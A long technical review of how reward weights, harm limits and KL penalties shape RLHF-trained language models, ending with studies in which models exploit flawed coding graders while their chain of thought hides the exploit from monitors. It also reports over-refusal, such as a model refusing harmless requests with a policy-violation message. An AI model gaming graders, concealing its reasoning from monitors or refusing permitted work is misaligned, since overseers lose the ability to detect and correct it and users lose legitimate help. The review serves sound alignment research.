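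Both sweeps keep β fixed as the weights change, so the model can drift further from the reference at some weights than at others. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on HH-RLHF at a series of weights, adjusting β during each run to hold the KL divergence near 0.1. They also scored the results with larger reward models than those used in training, which makes reward hacking less likely to inflate the scores. If their KL target refers to whole responses, Pinsker's inequality implies that no behavior's rate could differ from the reference model's by more than about 22 percentage points at any weight. Their curve would then be a poor guide to training runs that drift further.

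### What happens between the points

Results at four or five weights will usually look like a smooth curve, even if behavior changes abruptly between them. The scores in the table show how much such a grid could miss. Suppose training could produce only three of those models: one trained on harmlessness alone, which refuses most prompts; one trained on helpfulness alone; and the balanced one from Li and colleagues' method. A weighted sum of their scores favors the harmlessness-only model until the helpfulness weight reaches 0.26, the balanced model from there to 0.91, and the helpfulness-only model above that.

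A developer who tested weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would see the same balanced model each time and conclude that the weight hardly matters. Past 0.91, the share of harmless responses would fall from 84% to 39%. Real training can produce many policies between these three, which would make both switches more gradual. But the switches could be very sharp on individual prompts. Suppose a prompt had only two likely responses, whose scores matched the average scores of the two models on either side of a switch. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy would go from choosing one of them 10% of the time to 90% over a weight change of about 0.01, a twentieth of the 0.2 step between the tested weights.

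The shape of the trade-off curve determines whether behavior changes gradually or abruptly as the reward weights change. Takakura and colleagues give a toy example in which a response is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are $1-y^2$ and $1-(1-y)^2$. Without a KL penalty, if the first reward has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, the best response is $y=1-w$, so moving the weight by 0.01 moves the response by 0.01. If the rewards are instead $1-y$ and $y$, the best response is 1 at any weight below 0.5 and 0 at any weight above it. The curved rewards produce gradual change because they have diminishing returns. As a response gets closer to fully satisfying one objective, each further gain on that objective requires a larger loss on the other.

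Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. All pairs of helpfulness and harmlessness scores with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the best policy is where the highest such line touches the trade-off curve. Changing the weights tilts the line. The point of contact slides along the curve where it bulges outward but jumps across any dent, so no fixed weights reach the policies inside the dent. A model could in principle achieve average scores in between by refusing on some attempts and complying on others, but a weighted sum never scores that mixture above the better of the two behaviors.

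*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates how narrow the transition can be under GRPO. It models a main reward and an auxiliary reward competing for the same policy, not harmlessness itself, and the calculation follows the average course of training exactly. In one setting, training ends in a mixture of behaviors when the auxiliary weight is between 0.78 and 1 times the main weight, and in a single behavior otherwise. If the two weights sum to one, this band runs from 0.44 to 0.50 for the auxiliary weight, so a sweep at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would miss it. The band's position also depends on the prompt, so the same global weight can be on different sides of the transition for different prompts.

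The effect of a weight also depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO adds the weighted rewards before normalizing the total, so a reward whose scores vary widely can still dominate another with the same weight. The GDPO variant normalizes each reward before adding them, so the weights determine the balance more directly. In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the helpfulness and safety rewards conflicted on a substantial share of responses throughout training. They propose excluding those responses from the update. This improved average scores on both objectives, but it removes training signal from the cases where the balance between them matters.

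### A harm limit instead of a weight

In 2023 Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF, in which the developer chooses a limit on harm and training finds the weight. One model scores helpfulness, $r$, and another scores harm, $c$. Training then seeks

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le d$$

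The model is trained to maximize helpfulness minus a multiplier λ times harm. Training raises λ while average harm is above the limit $d$ and lowers λ while it is below.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed multipliers of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. At 0.5 and below, training improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and at 5 and above it did the reverse. At 1 and 2 the model improved on both, though less than with Safe RLHF. The usable range therefore begins somewhere between 0.5 and 1 and ends somewhere between 2 and 5. The tested multipliers were too widely spaced to locate these limits more precisely.

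A small change in the limit has a more predictable effect on average harm than a small change in a fixed weight. Suppose a model can either refuse, with a harm score of −10, or comply, with a score of +10, and compliance earns more reward for helpfulness. Without a KL penalty, the best policy complies 50% of the time under a limit of 0 and 45% of the time under a limit of −1. Under a fixed weight, the same model would either always comply or always refuse. When the limit is active, tightening it by a small amount δ lowers the best attainable objective by about λδ, so the developer can use the final value of λ to estimate how much the objective would fall under a slightly tighter limit. When average harm is already well below the limit, λ falls to zero and small changes in the limit have no effect.

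Li and colleagues ran Safe RLHF on their Mistral model with the limit on average harm set to 0 and λ, the weight on harmlessness, starting at 1. The starting model's average harm was already below the limit, at −1.78, and they suspect that λ therefore fell quickly and left harmlessness with little influence. Training made the model more helpful but no safer, and the share of harmless responses went from 69% to 68%. The same method with the same limit can therefore work very differently depending on the starting model.

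The result also shows a weakness of limiting only average harm. The trained model's average harm was −1.83, well within the limit, yet almost a third of its responses were harmful because very safe responses offset them in the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. Later methods described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) require the limit to hold with high confidence, or constrain the whole distribution of harm scores.

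### Llama 2's safety cutoff

Meta used neither a weighted sum nor an average limit for Llama 2, the family of open models that it released in 2023. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, each with scores between 0 and 1, and used only one of them for each response:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}s(x,y)&\text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } s(x,y)<0.15\\ h(x,y)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

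Meta used the safety score as the reward for responses to prompts it had tagged as safety prompts, and for any other response whose safety score fell below 0.15. It used the helpfulness score for the rest. In Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe, and the cutoff caught 55% of the unsafe responses.

Moving the cutoff slightly has no direct effect on most responses but a very large effect on a few. A response to an ordinary prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.16 gets a reward of 0.9. If Meta had set the cutoff at 0.17, that reward would have been 0.16, while a response with a safety score of 0.5 would have kept its reward. Before training, Meta also converted the scores with a logarithmic formula that turns 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.16 into −1.7, and then rescaled them. With β at 0.01 or lower, as in Llama 2, a drop of that size would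 mean that the optimal policy almost never gave the response if the prompt had a high-scoring alternative.

Sensitivity to the cutoff therefore depends on how many responses have safety scores between the old value and the new one. These responses are most likely answers to borderline requests that nobody tagged as safety prompts. Meta didn't publish a comparison of different cutoffs, so how much changing the cutoff would affect Llama 2's refusals is unknown.

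### Borderline requests

A smooth curve of average scores is weak evidence that behavior is stable on borderline requests. The sweeps by Li, Chen, Takakura and their colleagues show average scores over whole test sets, not how often a model refuses borderline requests at each weight.

The most direct evidence comes from another Llama 2 experiment, which varied the amount of safety data rather than a reward weight. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, but the model made more false refusals, in which it declines a legitimate request because of a misplaced safety concern. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the false refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts written to resemble dangerous ones, it rose from 15%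 to 27%.

That 12-point rise amounts to about 25 prompts, and the change in training data was large, so the experiment doesn't establish how sensitive refusals are to small adjustments. But it shows that an average can stay flat while behavior on borderline requests changes considerably.

The covariance formula predicts this pattern, since it gives a sensitivity close to zero on prompts where the model almost always or almost never refuses. If the refusal rate is 0.01% on an ordinary prompt, 20% on a borderline one and 99.9% on a plainly dangerous one, a shift in the rewards that doubles the odds of refusal raises those rates to 0.02%, 33% and 99.95%. Users would notice the change only on the borderline prompt.

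A change in training can also improve helpfulness more on ordinary requests than on safety-related ones. Liu and colleagues scored their models separately on three sets of prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing standard GRPO with the version that discards conflicting responses raised the usefulness score by 0.52 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, but by only 0.11 on the safety-related prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 0.12 and 0.05. These comparisons change the algorithm rather than the reward weights, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much the gains vary across runs.

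*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) separates regular prompts from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It compares a harm multiplier that training adjusts between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the adjustable multiplier, responses to regular prompts were much like those from earlier methods, while nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreaks became safe. With the multiplier fixed at 30, every response to both kinds of prompt was within the safety limit, but many had very low helpfulness scores, including some that could have been both safe and useful. The comparison includes no multipliers between 10 and 30, so it doesn't show where in that range helpfulness starts to fall.

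## Sweeping the KL coefficient

In theory, lowering β always raises the reward that training optimizes, because a weaker penalty constrains the policy less. Researchers test this with a sweep, training the same model several times and changing only β. The results often differ from the theory. A stronger penalty sometimes raises reward, and two values of β can produce similar rewards but very different behavior.

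### Reward and the square root of divergence

Bai and colleagues recorded how reward grew as their assistant moved away from its starting point during training. This wasn't a sweep of β, but it showed a roughly linear relation between reward and the square root of the KL divergence. The covariance formula predicts the same relation for small movements. If σ is the standard deviation of the reference model's rewards on a prompt, the ideal policy gains about σ²/β in average reward, at a divergence of about σ²/(2β²). Combining the two removes β:

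$$\text{reward gain}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

With σ = 1, a gain of 0.2 requires a divergence of 0.02, and a gain of 0.4 requires 0.08. Both rise steadily as β falls in this range, with a 10% cut in β raising the gain by 11% and the divergence by 23%. The approximation holds only while β is large compared with σ.

Past some distance, higher reward stops meaning better responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized policies against the smaller ones. As the policies moved away from the reference model, the smaller reward models' scores kept rising, but the stand-in's scores rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the stand-in's score under reinforcement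 learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. This curve is flat near its peak and steep beyond it. Overshooting the best distance by 10% loses only about 0.5% of the peak gain. At twice the best distance the policy has lost 39% of the peak gain, and moving 10% further loses another 15 points. At 2.7 times the best distance, the whole gain is gone.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the stand-in's score. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, though they cautioned that this could depend on other training settings. If this holds generally, a small change in β is harmless for a policy near the peak but harmful for one well past it.

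### A steep range between two plateaus

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) swept β over ten values in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using 7-billion-parameter models. For each value, it reports the average reward of the last 400 responses in training, apparently from a single run.

| β | Reward | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | – |
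| 0.01 | −2.84 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | +0.07 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | +0.53 |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | +0.39 |
| 0.25 | −2.07 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | −0.14 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | +0.03 |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | +0.05 |

Reward rises by only 0.09 as β increases from 0 to 0.1, but by 0.92 as β increases from 0.1 to 0.2. It then drops, and varies by no more than 0.14 for β of 0.25 and above. A developer who tried only 0, 0.05 and 0.1 would conclude that β hardly matters.

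Reward also rose with a stronger penalty, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores at small β to unstable training. In their broader searches over training settings, the loss exploded in 37% of RLHF runs. The plateau below 0.1 may therefore appear because those runs failed, not because the models' behavior is insensitive to β. With one run per value, we can't tell whether a β above 0.1 reliably prevents failure or only makes it less likely.

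Sampling noise could account for all the differences within each plateau but not for the rise of 0.92 in the steep range. Individual responses from another of Mukobi and colleagues' RLHF models had scores with a standard deviation of 1.76, which implies a standard error of about 0.09 for an average of 400 responses. The peak at exactly β = 0.2 is less certain. They took the other settings from their best run, which had used β = 0.2, so they had tuned those settings to suit that value.

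### Similar reward, different conduct

The same project swept β for its training method, SuperHF, and in this sweep the researchers examined the model's behavior. In SuperHF, the model generates 16 responses to a prompt and trains, with a KL penalty, on the one a reward model scores highest. The penalty measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the usual one, so these β values are not comparable with those in the table.

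With β = 0, one SuperHF model refused to explain how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, replying that the conversation violated community standards. It gave the same message or a close variant to nearly every prompt designed to provoke harmful output, and to some ordinary prompts. That response scores well on dangerous requests, but the model learned to use it far too widely.

Two SuperHF runs differed only in the KL penalty coefficient β. The run with β = 0 reached the highest reward, but its responses became very similar to one another, a problem that measuring reward alone would have missed. The run with β = 0.35 received slightly less reward, and its responses stayed almost as varied as the starting model's.

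Mukobi and colleagues repeated the sweep from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, from two starting points. A wider range of β gave both high reward and varied responses when they started from a supervised fine-tuned model than when they started from the pretrained model. They also had GPT-4 rate responses for evasiveness, bias, relevance and empty pleasantries that score well with a reward model. The average rating was good over a wide range of β and worse at the extremes, which suggests that conduct is stable except at very low or very high β. However, the error bars come from only four category averages and are too wide to show where the ratings begin to drop.

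### Reward against divergence in later sweeps

Later sweeps usually plot reward against divergence, with one point for each value of β. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares its algorithm with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and to conduct dialogue. The two algorithms produced similar curves, but reward did not rise steadily with divergence on either task. Brown and colleagues attribute this to noise between training runs, which they had too little computing power to average out. A dip in reward between neighboring values of β in this sweep is therefore poor evidence of a threshold.

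GPT-4o mini also compared the two algorithms' responses and preferred the new algorithm's at every value of β on both tasks, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task and the intervals were wide. If the preference is real, models with similar reward and divergence can still write noticeably different responses.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, sweeping β for GRPO, other standard algorithms and their own method, DAR. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model separately for summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested each model on 1,000 prompts. DAR reached higher rewards than the other algorithms at a given divergence. But DAR regularizes the policy toward a blend of the initial model and the current policy, and the plot shows its divergence from that blend. Its curves are therefore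 not strictly comparable with the others. The plot also fits a quadratic curve to each algorithm's points, which would smooth over any threshold.

Across three seeds, DAR's helpfulness win rate against the starting model changed little as β varied. A cap on training weights may partly explain this. DAR gives each response a weight that grows exponentially with its reward advantage (in standard deviations above average) divided by β. He et al. cap this weight, and a cap of 20 worked best. At β = 0.05, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average already reaches that cap, if we ignore the factor for the reference model, so lowering β further can't increase its weight.

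The choice of reference model mattered more than the value of β. When He and colleagues removed the initial model from the blend but left β at 0.05, responses became needlessly long and 8% of them lacked the end-of-response token, a failure that sweeping β alone would not have revealed.

### Loss of variety at small β

A reward that only checks correctness does nothing to preserve variety among correct answers. Dymetman's toy model of three-token sequences lets us calculate the lost variety exactly. Measured by entropy, the reference model has as much variety as about 22 equally likely sequences. A policy that kept all nine correct sequences in their original proportions would have the equivalent of about 7. The trained policy has the equivalent of 12 at β = 0.5, 3 at β = 0.2 and just over 1 at β = 0.1.

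Below β = 0.1 there is almost no variety left to lose, so the curve flattens again. As β falls, the policy first moves closer to the ideal policy and then away from it. At the smallest values, it is almost twice as far from the ideal as the best policy the toy model could represent. This reversal does not show up in the reward, because the share of correct sequences keeps rising toward 100%.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) swept β on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. They first trained it without a KL penalty until its accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, which also became the reference model, with no penalty or with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Without a penalty, accuracy on the AIME problems soon fell even though the training reward kept rising.

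Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, a hundredfold range, only delayed the decline. At β = 1, a further tenfold increase, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. The sweep included no values between 0.1 and 1, so the change could be gradual or abrupt. When Huang and colleagues used the original pretrained model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly. They measured accuracy and divergence in the sweep, but not conduct such as the honesty of the model's stated reasoning, which β can also affect.

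To explain the decline, the researchers measured KL divergence in both directions after 100 further training steps. The usual penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Raising β sharply reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly.

The difference matters because reverse KL adds only a small penalty when a policy stops doing something the reference model did. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by method A half the time and method B the other half. If the policy uses B once in 1,000 attempts, reverse KL is 0.69 and forward KL is 2.8. If it uses B once in a million attempts, reverse KL is still 0.69, but forward KL is 6.2. A policy can therefore lose a method almost entirely with little additional penalty under reverse KL. Huang and colleagues prevented the decline in accuracy by adding one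 correct response from the reference model to each group of training responses.

### Why the same β has different effects in different code

Training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B. The reference model gives each a 50% probability, but the policy has drifted to giving A 90%. The true divergence is 0.37.

The simplest estimate, K1, is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the sampled token to the reference model's. It is 0.59 when the sample is A and −1.61 when it is B. The other common estimate, K3, is $r-1-\log r$, where $r$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. It is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Both average 0.37 over many samples from the policy.

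However, training depends on the slope of the penalty, and two estimates with the same average can have different slopes. The slope also depends on whether the code subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss. For the example above, the table gives the average rate at which each version pulls the log-odds of A back toward the reference model, per unit of β. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' training results in language models.

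| Estimate and placement | Pull toward the reference | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 (the correct value) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 (pushes away) | Partial or complete collapse |

When K1 is in the reward, it lowers the reward for A, which the policy overuses, and raises it for B, as intended. When K1 is in the loss, it lowers the probability of whichever token the policy sampled, regardless of the reference model. The policy samples A nine times as often as B, but each sample of B moves the log-odds nine times as far in the other direction, so the effects cancel on average.

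Using K3 in the loss gives the gradient of forward KL instead of reverse KL. In the example, this gradient is twice as large as the correct penalty's at the same β, and about ten times as large if the policy's probability of A rises to 99%. Using K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign, because it penalizes B more heavily than A even though B is the token the policy underuses.

This complicates Huang and colleagues' explanation for the loss of variety. Their main experiments placed K3 in the loss, which should discourage the policy from abandoning methods that the reference model uses. They saw the same decline with a different estimate that has the correct slope for reverse KL, so the choice of estimate doesn't seem to be the cause. Sampling may be part of the reason, because K3 in the loss protects a rare method mainly through samples that still use it, and a policy that has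 nearly abandoned the method produces few of those.

Shah and colleagues also compared the two stable versions, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with K1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests, and 19% higher on three science tests, than one trained with K3 in the loss. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. Putting K1 in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct slope, as does putting K3 in both. These two combinations each beat K3 in the loss alone on the Qwen model at β = 0.1. These tests all measured accuracy, so they don't show how much the choice affects refusals, flattery or honesty.

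The popular training libraries veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL each require particular settings to place K1 in the reward, so a reported β is hard to interpret without those settings.

Whether a penalty helps also depends on how current the training samples are. In large training runs, the copy of the model that writes responses often lags several updates behind the copy that learns from them. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game with lags of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a penalty, and a β of 0.005 stabilized it whether the penalty was applied as K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. When they trained the same model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, with no lag, it did best without a penalty.

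Even with identical code, the same β can imply different targets for different models. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Dymetman calculates that an ideal policy reaches 90% accuracy at β = 0.45 when the reference model is correct half the time. When the reference model is correct 10% of the time, the ideal policy reaches only 50% at the same β and needs β = 0.23 to reach 90%.

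Finally, β may change during training. Mukobi and colleagues adapted their RLHF settings from an earlier recipe that lowered β from 0.2 to 0.1 as training went on, but they kept it at 0.2. In their sweep, those two values are at opposite ends of the steep range, so two runs that start at β = 0.2 could end very differently if only one lowers it to 0.1.

Other code adjusts β to reach a target divergence, as Takakura and colleagues did in their weight sweep. It raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when below. The target then matters more than the starting value of β. By the square-root relation, raising the target by 10% increases the reward gain by about 5%. A sweep of starting values could show little change in behavior, even if behavior would change sharply if β were held fixed at each value.

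## A small KL penalty and the honesty of a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and automated monitors read it to catch misbehavior that the answer alone may not reveal. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches what the model then does. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a KL penalty with β = 0.02 made some models' reasoning much less faithful. These models still cheated on their coding tasks, but their reasoning no longer mentioned it.

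### The experiments

The work began as a reproduction of an Anthropic experiment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks whose automatic graders had known flaws. The models learned to exploit the flaws and then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated this with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). It used programming problems that the models could rarely solve honestly. In the main version, the prompt described the grader's flaws and told the model not to exploit them. Code that passed the tests earned 4 points, and correctly formatted reasoning earned 1.

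The KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking. Each model was trained with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and the models learned to exploit the grader at most of these values, although Olmo-3-32B learned faster when β was lower.

The KL penalty seemed to change the model's reasoning. With β = 0.02, Olmo-3-32B often wrote an earnest attempt to solve the problem and then submitted code that exploited the grader. Without the penalty (β = 0), its reasoning usually described the exploit. A pair of Olmo-3-7B runs showed the same pattern, even though the prompt required the model's reasoning to match its output. Because there were so few runs, Golechha and colleagues did not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

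Their follow-up, *KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, repeated the Olmo-3-32B comparison with three random seeds. A language model judged a response unfaithful if the code used an exploit that the reasoning didn't mention, or if the reasoning mentioned an exploit that the code didn't use. The reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In Qwen-2.5-32B, with one run per setting, unfaithful reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

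The Qwen result is an average rise of 1.5 percentage points for each 0.001 added to β, but the rise may not be steady, because the judge compared only β = 0 with β = 0.02. For the runs at 0.005, Golechha and colleagues used a keyword search, which also counts reasoning that mentions an exploit only to reject it. Faithfulness could fall gradually as β rises, or most of the change could come from adding any penalty at all.

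### How the penalty acts on the reasoning

The reward for passing the tests depends only on the code, but the KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. UK AISI argues that the penalty therefore works as an unintended reward on the reasoning text. It favors reasoning that resembles the reference model's, which is usually an honest attempt to solve the programming problem.

The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the loss, but it may be the only difference between the scores of two responses that earn the same task reward. Suppose both submit the same exploiting code and earn 4 points for passing the tests, but only one describes the exploit in its reasoning. If that description adds 5 to the response's divergence, the penalty at β = 0.02 lowers its score by 0.1 points, or 2.5% of the task reward.

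When β is far smaller than the reward, the exact solution for the best policy is close to the reference model restricted to its successful responses. Suppose the reference model describes an exploit in 1% of its responses and uses it in half of those. It also uses the exploit in 1% of the remaining responses, without describing it. About two-thirds of its successful responses that use the exploit then leave it out of the reasoning, and the same is true of the best policy. If the reference model used the exploit in only 0.01% of the remaining responses, the share would be about 2%. The penalty should therefore make reasoning unfaithful mainly when the model can use an exploit without writing about it first.

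In this idealized calculation, β = 0.02 and β = 0.04 give practically the same result. At β = 0, all successful responses score equally, so the kind of reasoning the model ends up with depends on the course of training. Adding a small penalty could therefore matter much more than doubling it. The size of β could still matter if training stops short of the optimum.

A reader of the first study by Golechha and colleagues found evidence that the exploits needed no reasoning. The reader deleted the reasoning from one of the released models' responses and had the model continue from there. All 20 samples still exploited the grader, although the model could no longer make a serious attempt at the problem.

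In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related theoretical argument about a different kind of training, in which models earn reward when their final answer matches the majority of their own attempts. Because the KL penalty adds up token by token, changing a short answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the long reasoning before it. Training therefore tends to change mainly the answer. They did not vary β to test this, so their argument supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly.

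UK AISI also considered that the models might have memorized the exploits or had a strong habit of writing earnest solutions. Neither explanation fully accounts for the Olmo-3-32B results, because the same model learned the same exploits without a penalty and described them. A strong habit could explain why Qwen's reasoning was already unfaithful 70% of the time at β = 0.

### Two checks on the explanation

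In the first check, UK AISI applied the penalty only to the final code. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, to about 50%. The result supports the explanation, but the rate was still higher than in the runs with no penalty, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning was not the only cause. A penalty on the code alone might even favor faithful reasoning, since the reference model is more likely to write exploiting code after describing the exploit. UK AISI reports no repeated seeds for this check, so seed noise could account for part of the gap.

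In the second check, the KL penalty stayed in place and the model lost 0.5 points whenever the judge found its reasoning unfaithful. The deduction was an eighth of the 4 points for passing the tests, yet the reasoning became almost entirely faithful. At β = 0.02, describing an exploit would have to add 25 to the KL divergence to lower the reward by the same 0.5 points. The result matches Xu's point about small rewards that break ties.

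The same judge supplied the penalty and measured the result, so the improvement may be partly specific to that judge. UK AISI was also unsure what side effects training directly on faithfulness might have.

The faithfulness penalty made the model open about its cheating but did not stop it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to repair code, where training for faithfulness made the shortcuts visible in the reasoning but did not remove them. Under every training method, the models came to pass nearly all the tests they could see but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

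### Unfaithful reasoning without a penalty

A model can reason unfaithfully without a KL penalty, as Qwen's 70% rate at β = 0 shows. Olmo-3-32B also did so in one set of runs, which followed a recipe with β fixed at 0. Golechha and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about the exploits, then also described the exploits in the prompt. According to the keyword search, the model exploited the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning.

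Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found the problem in a broader set of experiments. Their training objective had no KL term. They trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks, with three seeds each. Each task had a reward that contradicted its purpose. In one, the prompt set a word limit but the model earned reward only for exceeding it.

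By the end of training, the models showed the wrongly rewarded behavior in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses with that behavior. In the word-limit task, models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit and then wrote responses up to three times too long.

The prompts may explain part of the difference from Olmo-3-32B, which usually described its exploits when trained without a penalty. UK AISI named the grader's flaws in its prompts, which gave the model a reason to discuss them. Yan and Hewitt didn't mention the flawed reward in theirs, and the models mostly reasoned about the request in the prompt. In a second round of training, Yan and Hewitt added a description of the reward to the prompt for half of the training responses. The monitor then flagged 85% of the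 responses that showed the behavior when the test prompts didn't include that description. The wording of the training prompts could therefore affect faithfulness as much as β does.

Their results also show that faithfulness can vary a lot between seeds. On the coding task, the 20-billion-parameter model showed the wrongly rewarded behavior in 67% of responses, with a spread of only 3 points across seeds. But the monitor's ability to detect this behavior from the reasoning, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.27 with a spread of 0.27. In some runs, the reasoning had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code". This variation is a reason for caution about the Qwen comparison, which had only one run per setting.

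### Misalignment in other tests

Models with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of models with unfaithful reasoning on UK AISI's tests of wider misalignment, which covered behavior such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. This was true both for models trained without a KL penalty and for those trained with the penalty and the added reward for faithfulness. The difference therefore seems to depend on the reasoning rather than on β alone.

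UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating may learn it more deeply and apply it more widely, while a model that doesn't may have learned only a narrow way to cheat. If so, a KL penalty that makes cheating harder to notice could also limit its spread to other behavior. But the tests could be missing misalignment in the models with unfaithful reasoning. Golechha and colleagues warn that misalignment is harder to detect in such models because they don't reason openly about their goals.

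The first study's scores are less clear. Olmo-3-7B had an overall misalignment score of 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. Most of each score came from the test about framing a colleague, where the model scored 18% at both settings. From these numbers alone, β seems to hardly matter.

However, the two Olmo-3-7B models may not be comparable. In a reply to a reader, the researchers said that Olmo-3-7B had not learned to exploit the grader at β = 0, but an appendix to the study reports similar rates of exploitation in runs at β = 0 and β = 0.02. If the reply is right about the model they scored, the comparison can't show how β affects the spread of misalignment from reward hacking, because only one model had learned to hack.

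Olmo-3-32B had a larger difference in another sweep, scoring 8.6% at β = 0 and 4.4% at β = 0.1 with the same style of prompt. But seed noise could explain a gap of this size. Two Olmo-3-7B runs that differed only in seed scored 10.1% and 14.8%, and on the test about framing a colleague they scored 44% and 71%.

### Relevance to larger training runs

The training tasks had only three exploits, which worked on nearly every problem, so the models could learn them without much reasoning. If the flaws were more varied, a model might have to work out each exploit in writing, and the task reward would then favor reasoning that describes the exploit. However, UK AISI found that existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could almost always identify known exploits in several test environments without writing out any reasoning.

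Little is known about whether the leading laboratories use a KL penalty on reasoning. UK AISI notes that DeepSeek and Kimi, model families from two Chinese developers, have been trained with one or something equivalent. The recipe for DAPO, the variant of GRPO used in these experiments, recommends leaving the penalty out. More advanced models might also have more faithful reasoning to begin with, or be trained for it.

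UK AISI argues that companies that say they don't train on their models' reasoning should disclose any KL penalty that covers the reasoning. Developers use the penalty partly to keep reasoning readable, so removing it could let the reasoning drift into text that people can't follow.

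## Changing one reward model in a mixture

Developers can change what a model is trained to do by retraining one of its reward models, even if they keep all the reward weights and penalties the same. They might retrain it to add newer human comparisons or correct a known error. Even if the new reward model is as accurate as the old one, it will score some responses differently, and reinforcement learning can magnify those differences.

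### The Policy Cliff experiment

Xu tested such a change on a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads both images and text. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general requests, and each category had its own reward model.

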